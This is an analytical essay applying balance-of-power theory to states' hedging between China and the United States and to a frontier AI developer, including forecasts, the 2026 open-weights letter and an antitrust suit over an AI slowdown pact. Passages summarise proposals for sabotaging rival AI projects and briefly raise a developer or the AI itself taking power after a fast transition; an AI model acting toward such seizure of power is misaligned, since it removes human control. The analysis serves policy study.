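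Vietnam has avoided both balancing and bandwagoning. It has a long land border with China and competing claims at sea, and it forbids foreign bases and military alliances. In September 2023 it raised its relations with the United States to the highest diplomatic rank it grants. Three months later it hosted Xi Jinping and endorsed his language about a shared future for the two countries. When Xi returned in April 2025, the two governments signed 45 agreements.

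In November 2025 South Korea agreed with Washington to raise its defence spending to 3.5% of national income and won American support for building nuclear-powered submarines. In January 2026 its president, Lee Jae-myung, made a state visit to Beijing. South Korea arms mainly against North Korea, so its military budget cannot be read simply as a response to China.

Surveys find the same division among people who follow or make policy. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics, business people and others in Southeast Asia whether their region should align with China or the United States if forced to choose. The United States led by 61% to 39% in 2023, China by 50.5% to 49.5% in 2024, and the United States again by 52.3% to 47.7% in 2025. Answers varied widely by country. In 2025, more than eight in ten respondents in the Philippines chose the United States, while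 about seven in ten in Indonesia and Malaysia chose China. The question doesn't offer the option of choosing neither, which is what most of these governments do in practice.

The definition changes the count here as much as it did for Italy in 1940. Japan has allied with the United States against China, the state that threatens it most, so Walt's definition counts it as balancing. The strict rule of Kaufman and colleagues counts the same alliance as bandwagoning, because Japan has joined the strongest state in the world against a regional rival. If China's power now equals America's, as some of the scholars who reject unipolarity believe, the strict rule gives no clear answer.

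Hedging could be a third outcome alongside balancing and bandwagoning, or a stage that states pass through before they commit. If it is a stage, states should leave it as the threat grows and should seldom return. The Philippines fits this pattern, since it moved towards the United States as its disputes with China worsened. But Vietnam has kept hedging, even after China killed 64 Vietnamese sailors in a clash over a reef in 1988 and moved an oil rig into disputed waters in 2014.

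India has moved closer to both powers at different times. It moved toward the United States after a deadly border clash with Chinese troops in 2020. In August 2025, days after American tariffs on many Indian goods rose to 50%, Prime Minister Narendra Modi travelled to China for a summit with Xi. Two months later India signed a ten-year defence framework with the United States. A theory of stages would have to explain why India, having begun to balance, resumed hedging while the Chinese threat was much the same. American conduct is the more likely cause, because a government that doubts its protector has reason to improve relations with the power it fears.

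Hedging looks like a lasting policy for states such as Vietnam, though for others it has been temporary. It requires two powers willing to compete for partners. If the United States withdrew from Asia, the governments between it and China could no longer hedge, and Walt's theory predicts that the weakest and nearest of them would give in to China first.

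## Expert arguments and forecasts about a frontier AI leader

Scholars developed theories of balancing for states with armies and borders, but a frontier AI leader may also be a company. *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior* (Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira 2024) applies Walt's four sources of threat to emerging technologies, including AI, in a study of how Western states responded to China between 2017 and 2023. Schweller's theory also requires a fifth variable, what the leader can offer those who join it.

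### Computing capacity, models and revenue

Papageorgiou and colleagues judge a country's overall technological power by index rankings, patents and market share. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that advanced AI chips could become the basis of economic power. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country's output will depend on how capable its agents are and how many chips it has to run them on.

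The United States is far ahead in chips. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts its share of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75% in May 2025, and China's at 15%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which counts chips by owner, estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. If power depended only on chips, the United States would already be past the security threshold, where even a coalition of everyone else is too weak. But much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a count of the chips in the United States' hands overstates how well it could manage without others.

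Companies depend on each other too. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Anthropic, a leading developer, gets its capacity mainly from Google and Amazon, even though Google sells competing models. Such a developer is arguably weaker than its models or revenue suggest, because a single supplier could restrain it without forming a coalition.

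AI capability is harder to measure than the number of chips a country has. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that capability tests are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead and both enter a war expecting to win. By Savic and Shirkey's reasoning, this uncertainty should make governments slow to balance against an AI lead. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026) argues that AI changes the sources of national power, and criticizes scholars for treating it as a separate capability. On that view, a lead would eventually appear in economic growth and weapons, and governments that counted the best models would miss much of it.

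### Distance, offensive capability and intentions

Papageorgiou and colleagues think proximity, Walt's second source of threat, is becoming less important because a cyberattack or disinformation campaign can start anywhere. If they are right, the oceans that made American power less alarming to other countries during the Cold War will do less to reassure them in future.

Dependence on a frontier AI leader may replace distance as a factor in how threatening states find it, though this too is an inference from Walt's theory. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. A government that runs its hospitals and tax office on one company's models is vulnerable to that company wherever it is based. Location still matters for data centres and chip factories, because they are fixed targets.

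Papageorgiou and colleagues assess offensive capability by how closely a country's civilian technology sector works with its armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues look at what AI might be used to build, and distinguish two levels of military advantage. At the lower level, a state could subdue its enemies without disrupting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that destroys their critical infrastructure. At the higher level it could disarm them, by finding their submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence that nothing could penetrate. The political scientist James Fearon doubts the second possibility. As Rendall and colleagues report, he thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks.)

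Levy and Thompson's comparison of land and sea powers suggests why the two levels matter. A leader that sells AI services and keeps trade open resembles a sea power, which other states seldom allied against. A leader that could disarm a nuclear state would threaten that state's survival, as the great land powers did to others. A company could move from the first position to the second without outsiders seeing any change in its products.

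Papageorgiou and colleagues judge intentions by looking at covert operations such as espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. Public statements also matter. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that such statements give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

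A leader with limited aims would need some way to prove that they are limited. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using AI hardware to back two kinds of promise. A state could promise that its AI work will not significantly change the balance of power, or only that it will not threaten other states' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents. The second promise might satisfy governments that behave as Walt expects, but those that behave as Waltz expects would want the first, which a state trying to stay ahead can hardly make.

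### What the leader can offer

Napoleon could reward his partners only by taking from other states. Software can be copied, so an AI leader could reward many followers without taking from anyone, and it should therefore attract partners more easily than a conqueror did. But sharing its best models widely would reduce its lead. Chips are also limited in the way land is, because two countries cannot use the same ones at once.

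Followers also need to know that the reward will last. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an arrangement in which the leader's model runs on secure devices that another state controls. That state could use the model privately and the leader could not withdraw it, though the model's developer could keep safeguards in place. Napoleon had no comparable way to make his commitments binding. But the guarantee would cover only the model already delivered, and a follower with a model two generations old may be almost as badly off as one with none.

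### Deterrence by threatened disruption

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rival great powers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. If one state's project succeeds, its rivals may lose their independence, and if the state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. Both risks give rivals a reason to stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

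"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly serious attacks that a rival could make on a leader's AI project. The rival would begin with espionage and then secretly corrupt a model's training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. These attacks would be hard to defend against. Burying a large data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

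Sabotage is balancing by weakening the leader, and it avoids the main weakness of coalitions because any rival able to sabotage the leader's project can act without waiting for others. If sabotage is as easy as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, each rival would gain by acting alone, although it might still pass the buck to another rival.

The prediction requires that rivals detect a dangerous project in time, can stop it, and believe the danger justifies risking war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. They think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take a similar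 risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

Whether a state attacks a rival's AI project depends on how likely it thinks the project is to bring the rival dominance. Suppose the state considers being dominated and fighting a nuclear war equally bad, and a strike on the rival's data centres has a 60% chance of stopping the project and a 30% chance of starting a nuclear war. The strike is worthwhile only if the state thinks the project has more than a 50% chance of bringing the rival dominance. A government that puts the chance at 10% will leave the project alone, however vulnerable the data centres are.

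Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to stabilize the standoff by agreeing on what each attack would mean, building data centres far from cities and accepting inspections. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects to relying on threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. The leader might also attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure AI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals.

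### Racing and the conflict it may provoke

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions hold, America's rivals must see its project as a threat to their existence and may attack before it is finished. A state could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, which contradicts the second assumption; if it could keep the project secret, which is unlikely for a project of such size; or if its rivals thought they could win the race, which would mean the race is close enough for the state to lose.

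They add that the winner might lose control of its superintelligence, and that even if it kept control, it might stop being a democracy, because whoever commanded the system would have enormous power at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. In an invented example, a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and restraint while the other races at 1. The state should show restraint if it thinks the other side is more than 50% likely to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better whatever the other side did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to reach a similar conclusion, that under certain conditions a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest.

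Inspections could provide the missing trust if they worked. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about them because they think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. This is the weakest step in their argument, since frontier companies sell their models to the public and could use the same data centres for both kinds of work. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary halt to fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify that the other side had stopped.

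Some analysts reject the premise that leading in AI would give a state a decisive advantage. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Chinese dominance in AI would not threaten America's existence, because America has a nuclear deterrent, and predicts several centres of power in the coming decades. If governments come to share this view, they will have much less reason to race or to attack. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American race could prompt China to start competing.

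### Joining the likely winner

Countries that can neither build frontier AI nor risk attacking a superpower have fewer options. One forecast is that they will side with whichever country looks likely to build superintelligence first, and will do so faster as the winner becomes clearer. In return, they would ask the leader to give them access to its best systems, let them inspect how it uses those systems, or train its AI to protect their sovereignty. This would be bandwagoning for safety if the leader were the main danger. A country that joined the United States because it feared a Chinese victory would instead be balancing under Walt's definition.

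*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this strategy of allying with one AI power the "Vassal's Wager" and considers it a poor bet. It succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war and respects its allies' sovereignty. If each had an independent 70% chance, all four would happen only 24% of the time. The allies could do nothing if the patron decided to violate their sovereignty, and in the three-power illustration, the prospect of a second war made the leader a bad partner for the same reason.

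In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, the same group therefore proposes that middle powers sign a binding agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence, without waiting for the superpowers to cooperate. The members of this counter-hegemonic coalition would be individually weak, and those with the most to offer the leader would have the best chance of making a separate deal with it.

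Forethought, a research organization, recommends a form of hedging in which Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and European countries would help the United States stay ahead of China in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier AI. They would keep China as a credible alternative, if necessary by threatening to sell it chips and chip-making equipment. They could also demand the means to disable American data centres if Washington later cut off their access.

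Later, the middle powers would insist that any American superintelligence be built to refuse to attack them. Forethought admits that this might require the United States to irrevocably hand power to AI, since a promise that Washington could undo by retraining the system would be worth little. It also expects middle powers to have less influence the longer they wait.

The plan relies on the United States needing help. Forethought says American companies will probably develop superintelligence, but also that it is unclear whether America or China will do so first. The more confident Washington is of winning, the less it will offer in return for support. It would still need Taiwan and the makers of chip equipment, but not a country that offers only diplomatic backing. Helping the United States win would also let it stop bargaining sooner, so the allies would need firm guarantees before they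 gave most of their help.

### Escape velocity

These arguments include little about how much time other states or companies would have to react. A 2026 essay, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, makes time the central question. It responds to a public exchange between the investor Gavin Baker and two Anthropic representatives, Amodei and Sholto Douglas, about whether a single company could become dominant.

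The essay compares the leader's power and how fast it is growing with other actors' willingness to combine, which it calls "coalescability", and their combined strength. The leader becomes a hegemon if it reaches the point of self-sustaining growth before the others can recognize the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. The essay calls this point "escape velocity". The concept adds speed to Fiammenghi's security threshold, which depends only on how much power each side has.

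Suppose a leader starts with 20 units of power and the rivals willing to combine have a constant total of 40. The table shows the leader's power when the coalition is ready to act.

| Time the leader takes to double its power | Coalition ready after 6 months | After 18 months | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40 | 160 | 1,280 |
| 1 year | 28 | 57 | 160 |
| 4 years | 22 | 26 | 34 |

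A coalition facing the slowest-growing leader is still stronger than the leader after three years. If the leader doubles its power every year, the coalition has to act within one year. Doubling the coalition's membership, for a total strength of 80, would give it only one more year, so recognizing a fast-growing leader early helps more than adding a few allies.

As evidence of speed, the essay cites the rise in Anthropic's annualized revenue from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. At that rate, revenue doubles about every two months and would reach about $2.5 trillion after another year. Such growth soon runs into physical limits. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that top developers have grown by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing capacity. Once they use most of it, they can grow only about as fast as total production, unless investment,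 already approaching $1 trillion a year, accelerates further. Revenue is also a doubtful measure of power because customers can leave.

The essay argues that a transition lasting ten years is much less likely to produce a hegemon than a sudden one. It cites Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan, which expanded faster than their enemies could coordinate and failed once they slowed down. The historical evidence for this argument is weaker than the essay suggests. It took direct attacks, not just time, to bring the United States and the Soviet Union into the war against Hitler. Qin's rivals failed to unite against it even though it took 135 years from its first reforms to conquer them. Speed may help a would-be hegemon, but it isn't necessary if the other states remain divided.

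One reader of the essay objected that copies of the same AI can probably coordinate with each other better than AIs from different developers can. If so, a leading company could keep growing past the size at which human organizations become unwieldy, and a coalition using several companies' systems would be at a disadvantage. Another reader doubted that a government would end up in charge after a fast transition and thought the developer or the AI itself was more likely to.

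### The Council on Foreign Relations survey

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked foreign-policy experts what they expected by 2035. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. CFR recruited respondents by email from its members and a network of foreign-policy institutes abroad. Among those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 39% rated their knowledge of AI technology at four or five out of five, compared with 73% for international relations.

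In CFR's questionnaire *AI and the Next Global Order*, respondents used one slider to show how many actors they expected to be able to build frontier AI, and another to show how far they expected governments to follow common rules. The questionnaire combines the two answers into four scenarios.

| | Fragmented rules | Common rules |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three frontier developers | Contested Hegemony | Regulated Bipolarity |
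| Dozens of frontier developers | Fragmented Multipolarity | Inclusive Governance |

More than 80% of respondents expected fragmented rules. On the number of developers, 46% expected a few and 54% expected many, and only 10% answered near the middle. So at least 34% of respondents chose Fragmented Multipolarity and at least 26% chose Contested Hegemony. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggest the split over developers reflects a technical disagreement. Some respondents probably think better AI will keep requiring more computing power, which few can afford, while others expect breakthroughs that make better AI cheap.

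The narrow majority for diffusion depends on the oldest respondents. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, as did 53% of those aged 50 to 64, but only 32% of those 65 or older did. Without the oldest group, about 57% would have expected concentration.

Respondents were doubtful about hedging by poorer countries. Asked how the Global South might find new paths to development through AI, 64% chose a technological change that makes AI cheaper to build and run, so at most 36% chose the option in which emerging economies play the major AI powers off against each other. Respondents were more confident that companies would gain power. Three-quarters expected non-state actors to become more powerful relative to governments, and nearly 70% thought AI developers and large technology firms would gain the most.

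The survey had no question about whether other countries would balance against a leader or join it. The slider's most concentrated setting was two or three developers, so respondents could not use it to predict a single hegemon. The results are better evidence of what people close to American foreign policy believe than of what will happen.

### How far to trust the forecasts

All these forecasts combine a claim about technology with a claim about how governments behave, and the claim about technology is less reliable. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many experts now expect this within a decade. Estimates that change this much in three years are a poor guide to when a leader might become dangerous.

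Some forecasters also have a stake in what they predict. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that American companies have used talk of a race with China to attract resources and argue for less regulation. Forethought's author, who lives in Britain, admits a bias towards middle powers.

The claims about governments are better supported, because there are many historical cases of both balancing and bandwagoning. Even so, Layne's forecast of a coalition against the United States had not come true after 13 years, and a forecaster who understands states' motives for balancing can still be wrong about whether they will act on them.

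Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome. Chinese officials can read American essays that predict or recommend permanent American superiority, and Walt's theory implies that they will resist more strongly if they take those essays as a statement of US intent.

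## How companies have reacted to a leading AI developer

In the late 1980s, computer makers took sides over Unix, an operating system that AT&T owned and many companies had adapted for their own machines. AT&T had agreed to develop the next version with Sun Microsystems, a leading maker of workstations (powerful desktop computers for engineers). Other manufacturers feared that this would give Sun an advantage, so in 1988 IBM, DEC, Hewlett-Packard, Apollo and others founded the Open Software Foundation to develop a rival version. AT&T and Sun responded by forming their own alliance, Unix International.

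*Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (Axelrod, Mitchell and colleagues, 1995) tested whether a simple model could reproduce the choices of nine of these firms. Robert Axelrod and Scott Bennett had first applied the model to the Second World War, using 1936 data on the strength of 17 European countries and their reasons for friendship or hostility, such as border disputes. Of the 65,536 ways to divide those countries into two camps, only two were stable under the model, and one of those matched the wartime sides except for Poland and Portugal.

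In the version for firms, a company prefers a large alliance because a standard with more backing is more likely to succeed. It also prefers to avoid rivals, especially close ones, because they would share the standard's benefits. Axelrod and colleagues measured size by share of the workstation market and treated two firms as close rivals if both specialized in workstations or both sold a broad range of computers. A division of firms into alliances is stable if no firm would do better by changing sides. Two of the 256 possible divisions were stable, and one of them placed every firm correctly except IBM.

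The fit is good, but the test is small. Ten of the 256 possible ways to divide the firms misplace at most one firm, so there is about an 8% chance that two picked at random would include at least one that fits this well.

In this model, a firm can join the smaller alliance without wanting to check the larger one. Suppose a distant rival adds half its size to an alliance's appeal and a close rival subtracts half. An alliance of one close and one distant rival, each of size 30, has an appeal of 0, while an alliance with a single distant rival of size 20 has an appeal of 10. The firm joins the smaller alliance to avoid its closest competitor, but a researcher who recorded only the alliances' sizes would call that balancing.

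Microsoft later threatened both Unix camps. In 1993, when Windows NT was about to go on sale, Sun, IBM and Hewlett-Packard agreed on a common Unix desktop.

### The open-weights dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to make it an open-weight model on 27 July by publishing its trained parameters for anyone to download and run. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40% lower cost.

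White House officials accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, that is, training its own model on Fable 5's outputs. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) reported that Moonshot denied it. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened to sanction Chinese firms that stole American technology this way. Reports spread that the administration might ban Chinese open models, though a White House official called them speculation.

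On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The headline overstated their agreement, since OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness and called for national rules that would let the government evaluate new models quickly.

On the same day, 179 startups wrote to the administration to oppose a ban, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). Many startups build on Chinese models because the models are cheap and easy to modify. Suhail Doshi, a founder, predicted that a ban would kill hundreds of companies and added, "It's great for Anthropic," according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

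Two days later, twenty-five organizations published a joint letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Besides Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, the signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir and the French developer Mistral. They argued that open models lower costs, keep customers from depending on a single provider, and let more people find and fix security flaws. They warned against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers" and asked policymakers to keep the frontier "plural".

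OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which mainly sell closed models, were not among the letter's first signatories, but OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, welcomed it. OpenAI soon signed, and Google joined over the weekend. By 3 August the version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that did not sign.

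Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wrote that a ban would shield American developers from competition without stopping hostile governments or criminals. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He agreed that open models strengthen competition, but did not agree that they necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, an attacker with a capable model might make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years.

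### Was it a coalition against Anthropic?

Anthropic looked like a leader whose power others might want to limit. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described it as the world's most valuable startup, worth $965 billion in May, whose models led most independent benchmarks. Its competitors, suppliers and customers had all signed a letter against concentrated control of AI, and some startups said openly that they feared having to depend on it.

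But the later signatures are hard to reconcile with balancing. On the first day, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described the letter as the rest of the industry opposing three closed-model leaders. Two of the three, OpenAI and Google, then signed it. They might have wanted to isolate Anthropic, but they didn't have to give anything up to sign, since the letter did not commit them to publishing their best models. By contrast, a state that joins a coalition usually has to pay for troops or risk an attack.

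Some of the same people had defended Anthropic a month earlier. In June the American government restricted the use of Anthropic's most advanced models on security grounds. The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that leaders from Nvidia, Adobe and Zoom were among those who urged the government to reverse the decision. They signed as security experts and might not have spoken for their employers. Still, Nvidia and Zoom both later signed the open-weights letter, and companies that wanted to weaken Anthropic would have had little reason to let their executives help it.

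Fear of regulation explains OpenAI's signature on the letter better than balancing does. The June restrictions kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI had to work closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that OpenAI feared officials would start deciding which models companies could sell. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison also read the letter as an argument against government limits. Fear of regulation does not explain Anthropic's refusal to sign, because no American developer had suffered more from official intervention. Anthropic wanted more safety regulation and was willing to bear some of the burden.

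The release of Kimi K3 explains the timing of the letter calling for open-weight AI models, which came a week later, though the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). If American companies had been balancing against a strong new competitor, most should have supported restrictions on it. Instead they defended access to open-weight models, because many of these companies were Moonshot's potential customers or suppliers rather than its competitors.

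Commercial interests best explain which companies signed first. More open models bring Nvidia more chip buyers, which it has reason to want because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to design their own chips. Replit, which sells tools for building software, wants cheaper models to put in them. Meta, Mistral and the model-sharing site Hugging Face promote open models. None of the first 25 signatories made most of its money by selling access to a closed frontier model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that how a company earns money helps predict its position.

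OpenAI is an exception to that rule, because its income depended on closed models. Google is a less clear exception, because it also rents out computers on which customers run open models. Sales interests and fear of regulation can together explain nearly all the signatures, without any wish to bring down a leader. The list of signatories would probably have looked much the same if OpenAI had been ahead of Anthropic.

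The 270 signatures also do not represent 270 separate judgements about who was dangerous, because once Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had signed, a small software company could gain publicity and goodwill by adding its name. Counts of treaties have the same problem when states copy one another.

The startups come closest to acting against a leader's power, although they were protecting an alternative rather than attacking Anthropic. Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build applications on Chinese models. Among larger users, it names Airbnb, which has a chatbot that runs on Alibaba's Qwen, and Cursor, a coding tool with an agent based on Kimi. A company that buys from Anthropic while keeping a Chinese model ready is hedging, but one that chooses a Chinese model only because it is cheaper is not reacting to Anthropic's power.

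Anthropic's isolation also varied by issue. On 28 July, the day after Amodei's post, employees of frontier developers published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support international tools for slowing AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers had helped to shape the petition. OpenAI and Anthropic were therefore on the same side of this petition within a week of taking opposite sides on another public letter.

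### Suppliers, investors and rivals

Companies have put far more money into the leading developers than into any effort to restrain them. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. In October 2025, Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its AI chips. That same month, OpenAI restructured, which left Microsoft with about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In November 2025, Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft.

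By the end of 2025, each of these four companies was supplying at least one developer that it also partly owned and competed with.

| Company | Supplies | Has invested in | Its own AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud computing to OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | MAI |
| Google | Cloud computing to OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic | Gemini |
| Amazon | Cloud computing to OpenAI and Anthropic | Anthropic | Nova |
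| Nvidia | Chips to most developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Nemotron |

A company can be a developer's rival, supplier and investor at once because it earns money from each role separately. Suppose that a cloud company makes $40 in profit when a customer spends $100 on its own model. If the customer buys from a partner developer instead, the partner spends $60 on the cloud company's computers, earning it a $24 profit. If the customer goes to a developer that uses another cloud, the company gets nothing. It therefore prefers to make the sale itself, but would rather lose it to its partner than to anyone else. An investment in the partner further reduces what the company loses when the partner makes the sale.

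States find it harder to separate their relationships in this way, because a neighbour that grows rich from trade may spend the money on an army. If a company loses to a leader, its shareholders may still sell the business, and its engineers can find other jobs. Companies can therefore join a likely winner more safely than states can, like the candidates in Waltz's example of party conventions.

Under Schweller's definition, an investor that backs the strongest developer in the hope of a good return is bandwagoning for profit. But companies are less committed to one side than the deals suggest. All three cloud companies sold capacity to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft invested in Anthropic after years as OpenAI's main backer. In July 2026 Nvidia put $5 billion into Safe Superintelligence, a smaller competitor founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Forlini describes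 this investment as a way to secure a long-term customer.

Exclusive deals, or large concessions to keep the leader's favour, would be better evidence of bandwagoning. The leader can also depend on another company. ChatGPT users have accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the remaining claims to arbitration.

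Customers have also aligned with the leaders. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion, and it rose faster in 2026. Business customers were still paying premium prices in July 2026, despite complaints about cost and restrictions. This alignment is weak, because a customer can sign the open-weights letter and still buy access to Claude. It would strengthen if switching became too expensive.

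### Cooperation on pace, and the lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI developers to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Amodei had written that the government should help mediate, or at least grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that the company had already been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. Lehane compared this with aviation, where competitors have long cooperated on safety (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree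 to collaborate on AI safety*).

The cooperation resembles what Schroeder called transcending, in which states try to resolve a shared danger through common rules. The companies said the danger was the technology itself. The cooperation was not balancing against Anthropic, since Anthropic's own head had proposed it.

A joint slowdown could still favour the leader. A competitor that needs three months at its present speed to reach the leader's current level would need six if both halved their speed. The competitor would agree to this if it feared an accident more than it wanted to catch up, or if it expected the leader to slow down more than it would itself. Developers outside the agreement, including Moonshot, would gain on everyone who kept to it.

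On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. They argue that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages, and they hope to represent all other paying subscribers in the country.

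The plaintiffs, who had no leaked emails or secret witnesses, described an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treated Amodei's essay as the offer and his competitors' replies as the acceptance. They used Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They did not allege that the safety concerns were fake.

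The companies can argue that each may decide on its own to slow down. Executives can say similar things in public without having made a deal. Lehane's disclosure weakens this defence because it shows direct contact between competitors, but working together on safety is different from agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

### How competition law limits coalitions

Waltz's comparison of states with firms in a market fails for coalitions, because governments can punish companies for combining. States have no government above them, so they may form any coalition they can hold together. No court could have fined Britain and Russia for combining against Napoleon, and the United Nations Charter expressly recognizes a right of collective self-defence.

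American antitrust law restricts some kinds of coalition much more than others. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1961, it has generally protected competitors who petition the government together, even if they hope to harm a rival. The signatories of the open-weights letter could therefore lobby jointly with little legal risk. If Nvidia, Google and Amazon had instead agreed to stop supplying Anthropic, they could have faced a claim of organizing an illegal boycott. The plaintiffs in the September case made a similar distinction, saying they did not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

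The law also limits joining, since competition authorities can block a leader from buying its rivals. These authorities have been more tolerant of supply contracts and minority stakes, which may be one reason the industry uses them so much.

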